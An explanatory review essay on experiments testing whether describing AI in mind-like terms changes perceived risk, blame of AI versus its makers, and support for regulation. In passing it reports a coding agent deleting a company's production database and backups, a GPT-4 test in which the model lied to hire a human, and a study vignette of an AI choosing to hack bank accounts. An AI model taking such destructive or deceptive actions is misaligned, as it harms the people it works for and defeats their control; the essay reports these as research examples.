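# Does describing AI as having a mind raise perceived risk and support for regulation?

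## The claim and how it can be tested

People often describe artificial intelligence in words they usually reserve for humans, saying that a chatbot "thinks", a model "wants" to please, or an agent "decides" to break a rule. Psychologists call this habit anthropomorphism, and it is much older than computers. Its use for AI is now publicly disputed. Some critics hold that such wording frightens people or oversells the technology, while others fear that strictly mechanical wording hides real dangers. Both views are claims about how wording affects readers, so experiments can test them.

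Descriptions of a 2026 incident show how much the wording about AI can vary. On 24 April a coding agent (a program that carries out software tasks with little supervision) deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. In Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, the agent deletes the data and then "confesses". Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company’s Entire Database*, likened such programs to double agents who sabotage a company from the inside. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, attributes the deletion to the agent's "autonomous decision". The same event can also be described without implying a mind: PocketOS was running a coding tool, which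 sent the company's cloud provider one command that erased the database and the backups.

Both versions describe the same loss of data, but readers of one may see the AI as a culprit, while readers of the other may see it as a faulty tool.

Mind-attributing wording gives an AI system thoughts, wishes, intentions or feelings. Agentic wording is the part of it that presents the AI as acting, planning or pursuing goals, while mechanistic wording presents the AI as a process or a tool that people use. The line between agentic and mechanistic wording is not sharp. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed such texts and found two separate features: the choice of verb (people "craft", machines "produce") and whether the AI is the actor in the sentence or an instrument someone uses. They count a sentence as free of human-like language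 only if it avoids both human verbs and AI as the actor. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone*, an appeal from a US privacy group, advise writers to replace "changed its mind" with "produced inconsistent outputs". Their replacement meets only the first of these two conditions, because the chatbot is still the actor.

The popular claim about wording has three steps. First, the wording of a text affects mind perception, which is how far the reader believes that the system has mental capacities. Second, mind perception affects perceived risk, which is how likely or how serious the reader judges harm from AI to be. Third, perceived risk affects support for regulation, which is agreement with rules, slowdowns or bans. Each step could fail while the others hold.

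People raise the question for different reasons. Critics of AI hype, such as Emily Bender and Nanna Inie in Tech Policy Press' *We need to talk about how we talk about AI*, object that human terms mask the limits of these systems. Those who advise journalists worry about alarm, and Davis argues in *AI needs a new vocabulary* that human terms can exaggerate the threat. In September 2026 the Associated Press Stylebook, a usage guide for American newsrooms, reminded writers that AI systems do not "think, feel, want or understand". Landymore (2026) collected indignant replies from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, the columnist Anika Collier Navaroli passed on the agency's advice to explain instead what a system does, how well, who built it and whom it could affect. Policy analysts are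 concerned with the law. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that statutes should keep the verb "decide" for people and institutions. Some researchers worry about the reverse error, which the philosopher Henry Shevlin, quoted in Hurley's *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (2026), calls "insufficient" anthropomorphism.

Much of this rests on the assumption that readers see AI differently when the words used to describe it change. Hou and colleagues call that assumption largely unexamined.

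### Fear, trust or nothing much

One prediction is that agentic wording raises fear of AI. *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an essay in Quanta Magazine, argues that people fear machines that want things, not machines that are merely intelligent. If this is right, people who read "the agent decided" should rate AI as more dangerous than people who read "the tool sent a command".

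A rival prediction is that human-likeness lowers perceived risk by increasing trust. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, reason that people trust a system more when it seems human-like, and that people who trust a source see less danger in relying on it.

Alternatively, the wording may have almost no effect, because readers respond to what a text reports. Hou and colleagues lean towards this view, which implies that a vanished database would be about as alarming whichever verbs the writer picked.

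The arguments about fear and trust concern different risks, so they conflict less than they seem to. The Quanta essay is about what an AI might do to people. Reani and colleagues define risk perception as a user's judgement of how risky it would be to follow an AI adviser's recommendation, for instance on an investment. Someone could willingly take savings advice from a chatty assistant and still expect AI to escape human control. A finding about one risk therefore does not settle the other. Treating the two as one causes a good deal of confusion in this field.

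### Agency and experience

Much also depends on which part of a mind the wording suggests. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) ran an online survey in which people compared 13 characters, two at a time. The characters included a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God, the respondent and a sociable robot named Kismet. In each questionnaire, respondents compared all 78 possible pairs on one question, such as which of the two is more able to feel pain. The 2,399 completed questionnaires covered 18 mental capacities, and the researchers then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together.

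The capacities fell into two groups, experience and agency. Experience, the capacity to sense and feel, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, consciousness and five others. Agency, the capacity to plan and act, included self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Experience explained 88% of the variation in the ratings, and the two dimensions together explained 97%. A character can score high on one dimension and low on the other. For example, respondents rated God high on agency and low on experience.

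The two dimensions went with different moral judgements. The more agency respondents saw in a character, the more they thought it deserved punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match), while experience was only weakly related to that judgement (0.22). Their reluctance to harm a character tracked experience (0.85) much more than agency (0.26). These are correlations over 13 characters, only one of them a machine, so we cannot conclude from them that changing a perceived capacity changes the judgement. They do give a reason to expect that "the model planned it" and "the model was sad" will have different effects, the first on blame and perceived danger and the second on sympathy and views about rights.

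In the more recent *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 US adults rated the agency and experience of 14 AI systems and 12 other things from 0 to 100. Agency covered how far the entity can make plans and work towards goals, and how far it can exercise self-control; experience covered pain and pleasure. Participants gave the AI systems low to moderate agency and very little experience, and rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. Agentic wording therefore builds on a view many readers already partly hold, whereas wording about feelings has almost no existing belief to build on.

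### Changing the words, the facts or the product

Studies that seem to ask the same question often change quite different things, and it pays to keep them apart before comparing any numbers.

In a wording-only test, the facts of a text stay fixed and only the description of the AI changes. Hou and colleagues edited published explainers into two versions, one human-like and one mechanistic. In a passage on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, the human-like version says nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the mechanistic version says nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Only this design directly tests the dispute over newspaper style, but even here it is hard to keep the facts exactly the same. In the passage on recommendation systems, the software that picks what people see on Netflix or Amazon, the human-like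 version says the systems influence what people buy. The mechanistic version says companies use the systems to influence what people buy, which adds an actor as well as using a plainer verb.

Other experiments tell participants that an AI has new capacities. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, invented an office assistant called Corion and gave participants one of two matched lists of seven facts about it. In one list, Corion can turn itself on at any time and acts independently of others; in the other, it can do neither. In the short story that followed each list, the autonomous Corion switches itself on when a breeze cools the room, drops its calculations and reads about wind and heat, while the other Corion stays off until somebody needs a sum done. Both texts refer to Corion as "themselves", so the human-like pronoun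 stays constant while the facts change, which is nearly the reverse of a wording-only test. Participants who worry more about the autonomous Corion have been told about a different and less controllable product, so their worry need not be an effect of wording.

Human-like design instead gives the product itself human features, such as a name, a face, a voice or a friendly manner. Reani and colleagues built several versions of a financial decision-support system that varied in how human-like they were, and tested them on 1,256 people. Participants formed their impressions by using the system, and these may be very different from the impressions people form from reading a headline.

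Outside the laboratory, the wording and the facts tend to change together. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told television audiences that GPT-4, unable to solve a CAPTCHA, hired a human to do it and lied that it had poor eyesight. The essayist in Quanta Magazine checked the transcripts and found that the researchers had instructed the model to hire a person, supplied the account and a credit card, and told it to use a false name. A calmer retelling that included those instructions would differ from Harari's in both wording and facts. If it left the audience calmer, no one could tell whether the wording or the facts were responsible.

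### Reading the experiments

Hou and colleagues randomly assigned participants to read different texts and surveyed them before and after, which let them compare how much each group's answers had changed. Simply comparing people who read alarming AI coverage with people who don't would prove little, because worried people may seek out such coverage. When chance decides who reads which text, the groups are alike on average in age, politics and prior fear, so any later difference between them beyond what chance would produce must come from the text.

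The comparison depends on what the control group reads. In a test of wording alone, that is the mechanistic version. Pauketat and colleagues instead gave their control group a text explicitly denying that Corion had any autonomy. They therefore measured the difference between asserting a capacity and denying it, which is probably larger than the difference between asserting it and leaving it out. The latter is closer to the choice a journalist makes. Experiments that find no effect need a further check, because the survey may not be sensitive enough to detect one. Hou and colleagues therefore gave an additional group unedited articles warning of catastrophe from AI, to see whether a single sitting of reading could shift opinions at all.

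Because studies use different scales, researchers convert their results into an effect size, d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary around their group's average. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

In the first Corion experiment, which had 254 participants, readers of the autonomous version rated Corion's autonomy at 74.7 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, and readers of the other version rated it at 11.6. The gap of 63 points is about 3.2 times the standard deviation of about 20, so d is 3.2. Such a large effect is expected, because the text had just told readers how autonomous Corion was. General mind perception rose by a d of 1.47, but perceived harm from AI rose by a d of only 0.28, or about half a point on a seven-point scale. With an effect of that size, if one person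 is drawn at random from each group, the one who read about the autonomous Corion will be the more worried about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if the text had no effect.

Effects usually weaken in this way as a chain of causes gets longer. If wording has some effect on mind perception, and mind perception has some effect on fear, then the effect of wording on fear is roughly the product of the two, and the effect on policy support is smaller still. In the Corion experiment, support for bans on advanced AI rose by a d of just 0.12, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. The experiment had enough participants to detect a medium effect but could have missed a real, tiny one. The sample is also too small to make much of the gap between 0.12 and 0.28.

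A reader who is worried about AI may still not want regulation. They may think governments would handle it badly, or that a ban at home would hand the technology to rivals abroad. They may want companies to pay for damage without wanting research to stop. Support also depends heavily on which policy the survey offers. Pauketat and colleagues averaged three items on banning advanced AI, one of which asked about a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans". Someone uneasy about an AI office assistant that acts on its own initiative has no particular reason to support that ban.

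## How wording makes readers see an agent, and whom they then blame

A writer can make a machine seem like an agent by making it the subject of a sentence, without saying that it thinks, feels, wants or plans anything. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, give two example sentences about an invented medical program. In one, doctors saved many lives by using Scan AI to find cancer early. In the other, Scan AI saved many lives by enabling doctors to find cancer early.

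According to the linguist David Dowty (1991), the subject of a transitive verb (one that takes an object, as in "the boy broke the window") tends to be understood as acting willingly, being aware, and making the thing happen. English also lets a speaker leave out who did it, as in "the window broke". In 2011, the psychologists Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky gave participants a story about a burning tablecloth. Some read that Mrs Smith "toppled the candle", and others read that "the candle toppled". The first group blamed her more and held her liable for more of the cost. A second team repeated the experiment in 2022, with its plan registered in advance, and found the same.

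Readers already know that Mrs Smith, as a person, has intentions. Putting a lifeless thing in her place in the sentence goes a step further, and linguists call this grammatical metaphor. Technology companies often do it. Petersen and Almor quote Google on Gemini, which can "understand, explain and generate" code, and OpenAI on ChatGPT, which "sometimes writes" wrong answers. OpenAI is admitting a fault there, but the subject of its sentence is the product.

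### Gas, viruses and obesity

Health researchers tested this kind of wording on other hazards well before anyone tested it on AI. In a 2014 experiment that Petersen and Almor cite, readers held radon, a radioactive gas, more responsible for harm when the text made the gas the agent. *Vicious viruses and vigilant vaccines* (2014) is the closest precedent for the AI debate because it also measured support for a policy. The researchers wrote a fictitious editorial in favour of mandatory vaccination against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, and gave 361 university students one of four versions. In each version, either the virus "preys on millions of people" or millions of people "contract" it, and either vaccination guards people or people guard themselves through vaccination. Making the virus or the vaccine the agent led students to see HPV as a more severe threat and vaccination as more effective,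 and it increased their support for making the vaccine compulsory.

This shows that all the steps in the chain can hold for some hazard, but not that grammar alone caused the effect, because "preys on" is transitive and also suggests a predator. Replacing "the system produced an error" with "the system hunted for a way out" in a text about AI would likewise change much more than the subject.

The direction of the effect also depends on what the researchers ask. UC Davis' *Language shapes perception* summarises a similar experiment on colon cancer by Meng Chen, Robert Bell and Matthew McGlone. Readers felt more susceptible to the disease after reading "I developed cancer" than after reading "Cancer developed in me". These health studies suggest that wording that makes the harm the agent, such as describing a virus as preying on people, can make the harm seem more serious without making it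 seem more likely.

Joseph McGlynn and Matthew McGlone compared sentences such as "obesity causes health problems" with "obese people develop health problems". According to the University of North Texas, readers of the first wording pointed more to genetics as a cause, while readers of the second pointed more to individual responsibility. This finding matters more for AI than the one about HPV because a chatbot always has a maker, and readers who blame the chatbot could blame its maker less. Firms don't ordinarily make viruses, so blaming a virus doesn't shift blame away from a firm.

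### Falling back on intentions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers one explanation for why a reader would take a program for a real agent when it is the subject of a sentence, despite knowing that it is a program. He described several ways of predicting what a thing will do. An engineer can work it out from the physics or the design. Someone who knows neither can ask what the thing would do if it had beliefs and goals and acted sensibly on them, which Dennett called taking the intentional stance. This is often the only practical way to play against a chess computer. The player assumes that the machine wants to win and knows the rules, and predicts its next move from that.

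In the three-factor theory of the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo (2007), people humanise a thing more when knowledge about humans comes to mind more easily than knowledge about the thing itself, when they badly need to predict or explain it, and when they lack human company. Wording mainly affects the first factor. The phrase "the model decided" brings human decision-making to mind, and a reader who doesn't know how the model works has no other explanation to compare it with.

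Petersen and Almor predict from this that people who know little about AI will see it as an agent or a tool depending on how the text describes it, while people who know AI well will be harder to sway because they already have a view of it. If experience makes no difference, the effect of grammar probably comes from a narrower habit of treating the grammatical subject as the cause, without imagining anything like a mind.

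People can take the intentional stance toward a machine, predicting its behavior as if it had beliefs, without thinking that it really has them. A person can say that the printer hates them and, when asked, deny that printers hate. In a study, a reader may likewise blame a chatbot in one answer and rate its mental capacities near zero in the next. Agentic wording could therefore affect blame without changing how much of a mind readers see in the AI.

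### The trial of Dr. A.I.

To test their prediction, Petersen and Almor wrote a story about a medical chatbot called Dr. A.I., made by the company Health A.I. The chatbot recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold, several people end up in hospital and one dies. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" accurate advice based on "what it knew" about users, and then "made an error". In the instrument version, the company created a model that "was designed to provide" advice based on the company's data, and a dangerous recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I."

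The researchers recruited 157 students from psychology and linguistics classes and dropped 35 who did not finish or could not recall the story, which left 122. These participants rated from 1 to 100 how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, and rated their own experience with AI. They also filled in a questionnaire on how much they tend, in general, to see minds in non-human things.

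The wording barely changed the AI's average rating, which was 49.9 after the agent version and 49.1 after the instrument version (d = 0.02, with a standard deviation of about 35). The median was 50 in both groups. Students disagreed widely, though, and their answers clustered at 0, 50 and 100. Some thought that a machine cannot be responsible for anything, and others held it fully responsible. Petersen and Almor therefore argue that means are not very informative here, and they used a regression designed for ordered answers instead.

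In that regression, students with little AI experience held the AI more responsible after the agent version than after the instrument version, and students with more experience did not (p = 0.032, meaning that chance alone would produce an interaction at least this strong about 3 times in 100). This fits the prediction, but it is modest support for a theory because the researchers examined several relationships across three targets of blame. Experience made a much bigger difference than wording. The quarter of students with the least experience gave the AI an average of 59.6, and the quarter with the most gave it 33.8.

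Even the "experienced" students were mostly first- and second-year undergraduates with little familiarity. The median self-rating of familiarity was 10 out of 100, and the most common was 0. The study therefore compares novices with slightly more experienced novices, and has little bearing on programmers or people who use chatbots every day at work.

The result for the company matters most politically, but it is hard to interpret. Petersen and Almor report that the agent version lowered ratings of the company's responsibility (p = 0.036), and more so among experienced students. Yet the raw ratings were higher after the agent version than after the instrument version, with a mean of 72.1 against 69.3 and a median of 72 against 71. Both results can be correct, because when a regression lets the effect of wording vary with experience, its figure for wording normally describes the effect on people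 at the bottom of the experience scale, not the average effect.

For both the AI and the company, the published test statistics are negative for wording and positive for the interaction of wording with experience. The paper presents this pattern as more blame for the AI among inexperienced students after the agent version, but as less blame for the company. Both interpretations can be right only if the versions were coded differently in the two models. The raw averages fit the interpretation that inexperienced students blamed both the AI and the company more after the agent version, and that only the more experienced students blamed the company less. The paper's closing argument, that agentic wording leads people of all experience levels to hold AI companies less accountable, needs to be replicated before it informs policy.

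The materials may also have made a clear effect harder to find. Both versions call the chatbot "Dr.", a human title, and in the instrument version the chatbot still generates the bad advice. Both versions also end with the families preparing a large lawsuit against Health A.I., which strongly suggests to readers that Health A.I. is liable.

### Beyond one vignette

Petersen's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought*, went on to combine judgements like these with eye tracking, which records where and how long readers look. Ratings are limited to what people are willing to say about a machine, but eye movements can reveal hesitation they never notice. Agentic wording made readers hold AIs more responsible for both good and bad outcomes, and made verbs that normally need a living subject easier to process when the subject was an AI. It also reduced negative agency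 bias, the tendency to suspect an agent behind bad events more than behind good ones. Petersen takes this reduction as a sign that readers had begun to treat the AI as an agent rather than an object, since people mostly notice objects when they go wrong.

Petersen describes the result as a high risk of unconscious anthropomorphism, especially among readers who already tend towards it. The Dr. A.I. experiment casts some doubt on the claim about those readers, because scores on its questionnaire about seeing minds in things did not help to predict blame. Reading "the AI noticed" more easily is also very different from fearing AI, and may only mean that the phrase has become familiar.

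Experiments on industrial robots support the idea that the audience matters, though not firmly. Kopp, Baumgartner and Kinkel (2022), in *How Linguistic Framing Affects Factory Workers' Initial Trust in Collaborative Robots*, studied robots that work next to people without a safety fence. In an online experiment, some factory workers read about a robot called Paul that "waits patiently" during the lunch break, and others about a UR-5 that somebody switches to idle mode. The texts also presented the robot either as a partner or as a competitor for the workers' jobs. The human-like text made the robot seem more human, but it raised trust only among workers who saw the robot as cooperative. The effect of human-like wording apparently depends on what readers think the robot is for.

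In a second experiment, reported in Kopp's (2022) German dissertation on trust in robots, *Vertrauen in Roboter und dessen Beeinflussbarkeit durch sprachliches Framing*, students read the descriptions and then worked with a real robot. This time the wording did not significantly change how they saw the robot, but working with it raised their trust considerably. Petersen and Almor cite the two studies as early evidence that experience protects people against the influence of wording, because the students knew more about robots than the workers did. They concede that the methods also differed, since the workers took part online and had only a text to go on, while the students were in a laboratory with the robot.

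Kopp's explanation is that wording influences people who cannot tell whether a new machine is a tool or a colleague, while those who have already made up their minds ignore it. Interviews and workshops before the experiments showed that people's views can be mixed. The workers dismissed human-like features as irrelevant, yet one joked that the robot should be blond, and another liked the idea of a workmate who does what you want without arguing. If Kopp is right, wording about AI should have less effect as people gain first-hand experience of chatbots, and more than a billion people now have some.

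### Who loses blame when the machine gains it

When a text persuades readers that an AI has a mind, they might blame the AI and, as a result, blame its maker less. Joo (2024) ran three studies on this in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, and the answer depends on how the question is asked.

In the first study, 180 people read about AI misconduct based on real incidents, such as a photo app that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. They divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. Each extra point of perceived mind, on a seven-point scale, was associated with about 3.8 more percentage points of responsibility for the AI and about 3 fewer for the company. The shares given to the programmer and the government did not reliably fall. The perceived capacity to feel emotions and have a personality predicted the AI's share better than the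 perceived capacity to plan. In the survey by Gray and colleagues, by contrast, deserving punishment was linked to agency (the capacity to plan and act) and hardly at all to experience (the capacity to feel). Joo reasons that people already grant AI some ability to think, so a hint of feeling is what makes it seem like a moral being. But this study found only a correlation, and blaming a machine may instead lead people to see a mind in it.

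Joo's second study was an experiment with 163 participants. In one version, an AI called Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking, coffee and Star Wars, decided the order in which hospital staff got COVID-19 vaccines. In the other, somebody used an AI-powered program to determine the order. The versions differ in grammar as well as persona, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two. Participants saw more mind in Tay than in the program, though not much (3.0 against 2.3 out of 7), and blamed it more. This time they rated each party's blame separately, so the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, and the company was not blamed less. Blame for the humans was slightly higher in the Tay version, but the difference could easily be chance.

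Making the AI human-like raised blame, but participants felt no more threatened by Tay than by the nameless program, and they liked and trusted it no less. This result counts against the idea that human-like description frightens people, although a single question about a vaccine-scheduling program is a weak test of fear.

The third study again asked participants, 101 in this case, to divide up 100% of the responsibility. An AI had shown violent videos to a three-year-old, and the text spelled out what the company, the programmer and the management team had done. When the text described the AI as "Tony", who could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar, participants gave it a larger share of the responsibility (d = 0.35) and the company a smaller one (d = 0.34). Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the expected direction and so halve the p-value, and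 got 0.04 for the AI and 0.045 for the company. With ordinary tests both would be close to 0.09, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The one-tailed test is especially hard to defend for the company, because Joo had not predicted which human party would benefit.

Much of the drop in the company's share of blame may be due to arithmetic. If the shares must add up to 100 and the AI's rises from 10 to 15, the others must lose 5 between them. The press release reprinted in Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* (2024) mentions that separate ratings showed no reduction in blame for the company, but Joo's comment in the release omits this and refers only to "reducing blame on human stakeholders". In all three studies, even the AI described as having a hobby got less blame than the humans.

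What the AI did seems to affect blame more than how a writer describes it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told British and American participants about an AI that hacked bank accounts, and varied how much of the plan was its own. When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user only asked for money and the AI chose the crime, the AI got 74 and the user 50. The AI's score was about the same, 73, when it also came up with the goal because it wanted more influence over society. Like the Corion experiments, this study changed the facts of the story rather than the wording.

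Two more results from Carro and Lagnado bear on the worry about firms. When the roles were reversed, a human who chose to hack after an AI had asked for money got 94 points of blame, 20 more than an AI got for the same choice, so people still judge humans more strictly. In another version, which added a developer who had skipped the security tests, participants judged the developer to be about as much a cause of the loss as the AI. Adding the developer hardly changed the AI's ratings but lowered the user's, even though participants rated everyone on separate scales. So when a text says what the company did wrong, readers seem able to hold both the AI and its maker responsible.

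*Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies, with 628 participants, of accidents in driving, medicine and war in which a human and a machine each acted on their own. Participants blamed whoever had broken a rule or standard, whether human or machine. In the third study, more blame for one meant less for the other. This is not clear support for the scapegoat theory, because the human and the machine acted separately in the same event, like two drivers in a collision. A chatbot's manufacturer, by contrast, may be at fault precisely for building and releasing the chatbot.

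### From blame to rules

Blame matters for regulation because rules bind people and firms. A regulator can fine Health A.I. and order it to test its product, but cannot fine Dr. A.I. If readers blame the machine, they might see less reason to bind the company. Brookings makes this argument in a commentary, without an experiment of its own. It says that the phrase "the system decided" hides a series of human choices about data, objectives, thresholds and deployment, and that responsibility looks clearer when the text says a company "configured, tested, and deployed" a model with known limitations. It recommends that lawmakers replace a phrase like "AI verifies identity" with a sentence that names the contractor, the developer of the face-matching software and the thresholds in use.

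Air Canada tried this defence before a Canadian tribunal, arguing that its chatbot was responsible for the wrong advice it gave a passenger, and lost in 2024. Blaming a chatbot doesn't necessarily protect its maker either. Carro and Lagnado mention two American teenagers who died by suicide after forming intense attachments to chatbots. Their families blame the chatbots and are suing the companies.

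Agentic wording could raise or lower public support for regulation. People who blame the machine may want the law to restrain it, just as students who read about a virus described as preying on people were more supportive of compulsory vaccination. On that reasoning, agentic wording would raise support for bans and pauses, which target the technology, and lower support for liability rules, which target the firm. A survey that combined the two kinds of rule might then show no effect.

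The claim that blaming the machine weakens the demand to regulate its maker is an assumption for now, because the blame experiments did not measure support for regulation. Petersen and Almor, Joo, and Carro and Lagnado asked their participants nothing about rules for AI. Meier and colleagues discuss what their findings imply for regulation, but they measured blame and causal responsibility. The responsibility items in the survey by Hou and colleagues would not be enough on their own either, since a change in blame is not evidence of a change in policy views. Testing the claim would not be difficult. McGlynn and McGlone measured both responsibility and policy support in their obesity study, and the Dr. A.I. experiment could do the same with two more questions, asking whether the law should make Health A.I. pay and whether it should ban medical chatbots.

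## The same facts in different words: effects on perceived risk

The blame experiments mostly measured whom people held at fault. Hou and colleagues tested something closer to the popular claim, that people worry more about AI after reading about it in human terms. Theirs is the most direct wording-only test so far, and it found almost the same level of worry with both wordings.

The researchers recruited 815 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and excluded anyone who had a degree in computing or had taken a course on AI. The median age was 37, and more participants leaned Democratic (43%) than Republican (26%). Most (89%) had used a chatbot.

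Participants each read one of five randomly assigned packets of three articles, seven or eight pages in total. Two packets explained large language models (LLMs), using a beginner's guide, a magazine feature and an OpenAI launch announcement. Two explained recommendation systems. For each technology, one packet used mind-attributing wording throughout and the other covered the same material in mechanistic wording. The fifth, which Hou and colleagues call the Doomsday packet, collected warnings about catastrophe. To check that participants read the articles, the researchers displayed the text in a small scrolling window that blocked copying, asked three questions after each article, and excluded participants based on their scores.

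### Taking the mind out of a sentence

Hou and colleagues' editing rule covers both the verb and the actor. "AI is being used to craft content" still counts as human-like because of the verb "craft," and "AI is producing content" does because AI is the actor. "AI is being used to produce content" avoids both, so it counts as mechanistic.

In the mind-attributing packet, OpenAI's announcement says the new models "spend more time thinking before they respond", while in the mechanistic packet they "undergo a more in-depth computational process before generating outputs". The magazine feature describes how two OpenAI researchers accidentally left a model training on sums for days instead of hours and found that it could add. In the mind-attributing version, such models struggle for a long time and then "have an epiphany", while in the mechanistic version their accuracy stays low and then suddenly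 improves.

The editing did not strictly follow the rule. Many sentences in the mechanistic packets still have the model as their subject, such as one in which LLMs "encode associations between words and concepts". The two versions are therefore more similar than the rule would have made them, which makes any effect of wording harder to detect.

The rewording also changed some facts. The feature mentions a team at OpenAI that was working on how to stop a hypothetical superintelligence "from going rogue". In the mechanistic version, the same team researches ways of "ensuring predictable and reliable outcomes from very advanced AI models", so readers of that version never see the idea of a rogue AI. This slip does little to weaken the result, because the two groups ended up very close.

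### The two wordings compared

Participants answered a survey before and after reading. Three of its measures concern risk, each on a five-point scale. For loss of control, participants rated their agreement with statements, for example that humans may one day be unable to turn AI systems off. For safety testing, they judged how far testing can prevent problems such as harmful use. For societal impact, they said whether AI is good or bad for society.

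The table gives the average change in each group. A higher score means more worry on the loss-of-control measure, more faith in testing on the safety-testing measure, and a more favourable view of AI on the societal-impact measure.

| Packet | Readers | Loss of control | Safety testing | Societal impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs, mind-attributing | 175 | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| LLMs, mechanistic | 162 | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
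| Recommendation systems, mind-attributing | 191 | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, mechanistic | 190 | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Doomsday | 97 | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

The effect of wording is the difference between readers of two packets that give the same facts in different words. Readers of the mind-attributing LLM packet ended up 0.12 points more worried about loss of control than readers of the mechanistic one, the direction the fear theory predicts. For recommendation systems, readers of the mind-attributing packet ended up 0.06 points less worried. Averaged across the two technologies, the difference is about 0.03 points on each of the three measures, on a scale that spans four points.

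Hou and colleagues made the same comparison for 13 outcomes with each of two technologies, or 26 comparisons in total. If wording had no effect, about one p-value would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance, but none did. The smallest, 0.052, was for a question about whether AI will match human teachers, which is about AI's ability rather than its danger.

### One result worked through

A large p-value cannot show that there is no difference, so Hou and colleagues relied on Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here, the first hypothesis is that wording makes no difference and the second is that it makes some difference. The researchers had to specify in advance how large a difference the second hypothesis predicts, and they used a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation (t) of half a point.

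BF01 is the probability of the data if wording has no effect, divided by their probability under the alternative hypothesis. A value of 1 means the data fit both hypotheses equally well. Hou and colleagues follow the convention that a value between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive, above 3 is moderate evidence for no effect, and above 10 is strong evidence.

The loss-of-control result for LLMs can be reproduced with a pocket calculator. The gap between the two wordings is 0.12 points, and its p-value is 0.122. A p-value of that size means that the gap lies about 1.55 standard errors from zero (z = 1.55), where the standard error measures how much the gap would wobble from one sample to the next. Dividing 0.12 by 1.55 gives a standard error (s) of about 0.078. The Bayes factor is then approximately

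BF01 = √(1 + t²/s²) × exp(−(z²/2) × t²/(s² + t²))

The square root term favours "no difference" because the rival hypothesis spreads its probability over a wide range of effects, most of them much larger than 0.12. With t = 0.5 and s = 0.078, t²/s² is about 41, so the square root of 1 + t²/s² is about 6.5. The exponential term favours a difference because the observed gap is not exactly zero. Its exponent is −1.20 × 0.976, or about −1.17, so the term is about 0.31. The product of the two terms is about 2.0, and the published figure is 1.94.

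For the LLM packet, the data are about twice as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had an effect of the size the rival hypothesis predicts, which is inconclusive. Pooling the two technologies raises the Bayes factor to 7.14, because the opposite results for LLMs and recommendation systems nearly cancel and because having more than twice as many readers makes the estimate more precise. The pooled factors for safety testing (7.96) and societal impact (8.21) are similar, and all three are moderate evidence that wording made no difference.

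The finding of no difference depends on the rival hypothesis it was tested against. Hou and colleagues set the width of that hypothesis at one-eighth of the length of the scale, which they treat as a small but meaningful effect. This gives a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points and an average distance from zero of 0.4 points. The Doomsday packet, with its three articles on catastrophe, also moved opinions of AI's impact on society by 0.4 points. Under the rival hypothesis, then, changing the verbs would have about as large an effect as changing the subject from how chatbots work to how AI might end civilisation. Evidence against such a large effect is a fairly modest result.

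Hou and colleagues checked how much this choice matters by repeating the calculations with a rival hypothesis half as wide and another 1.5 times as wide. With the narrower rival, the LLM result on loss of control falls from 1.94 to 1.09, which is almost no evidence either way. The result for recommendation systems falls from 4.88 to 2.58, from moderate evidence for no effect to inconclusive. So there is good evidence against a large effect of wording but little against a small one. The pooled effect on loss of control is probably between −0.1 and +0.15 points, based on a rough margin of error calculated from the published averages and p-values.

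### How small an effect could slip through

By a common rule of thumb, an experiment comparing two groups needs 16/d² people in each, where d is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations. With n people in each group, the measured difference has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, so n must be 2 × 2.8²/d², or roughly 16/d².

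Across both technologies, 366 people read mind-attributing packets and 352 read mechanistic ones. Groups of that size can reliably detect a d of about 0.21, just above what is conventionally called small. Detecting a d of 0.1 would take 1,600 people per group. For the LLM packets alone, the smallest reliably detectable d is about 0.31. The observed gap of 0.12 points corresponds to a d of roughly 0.17, so if it were real, reliably detecting it would take around 550 readers of each LLM version.

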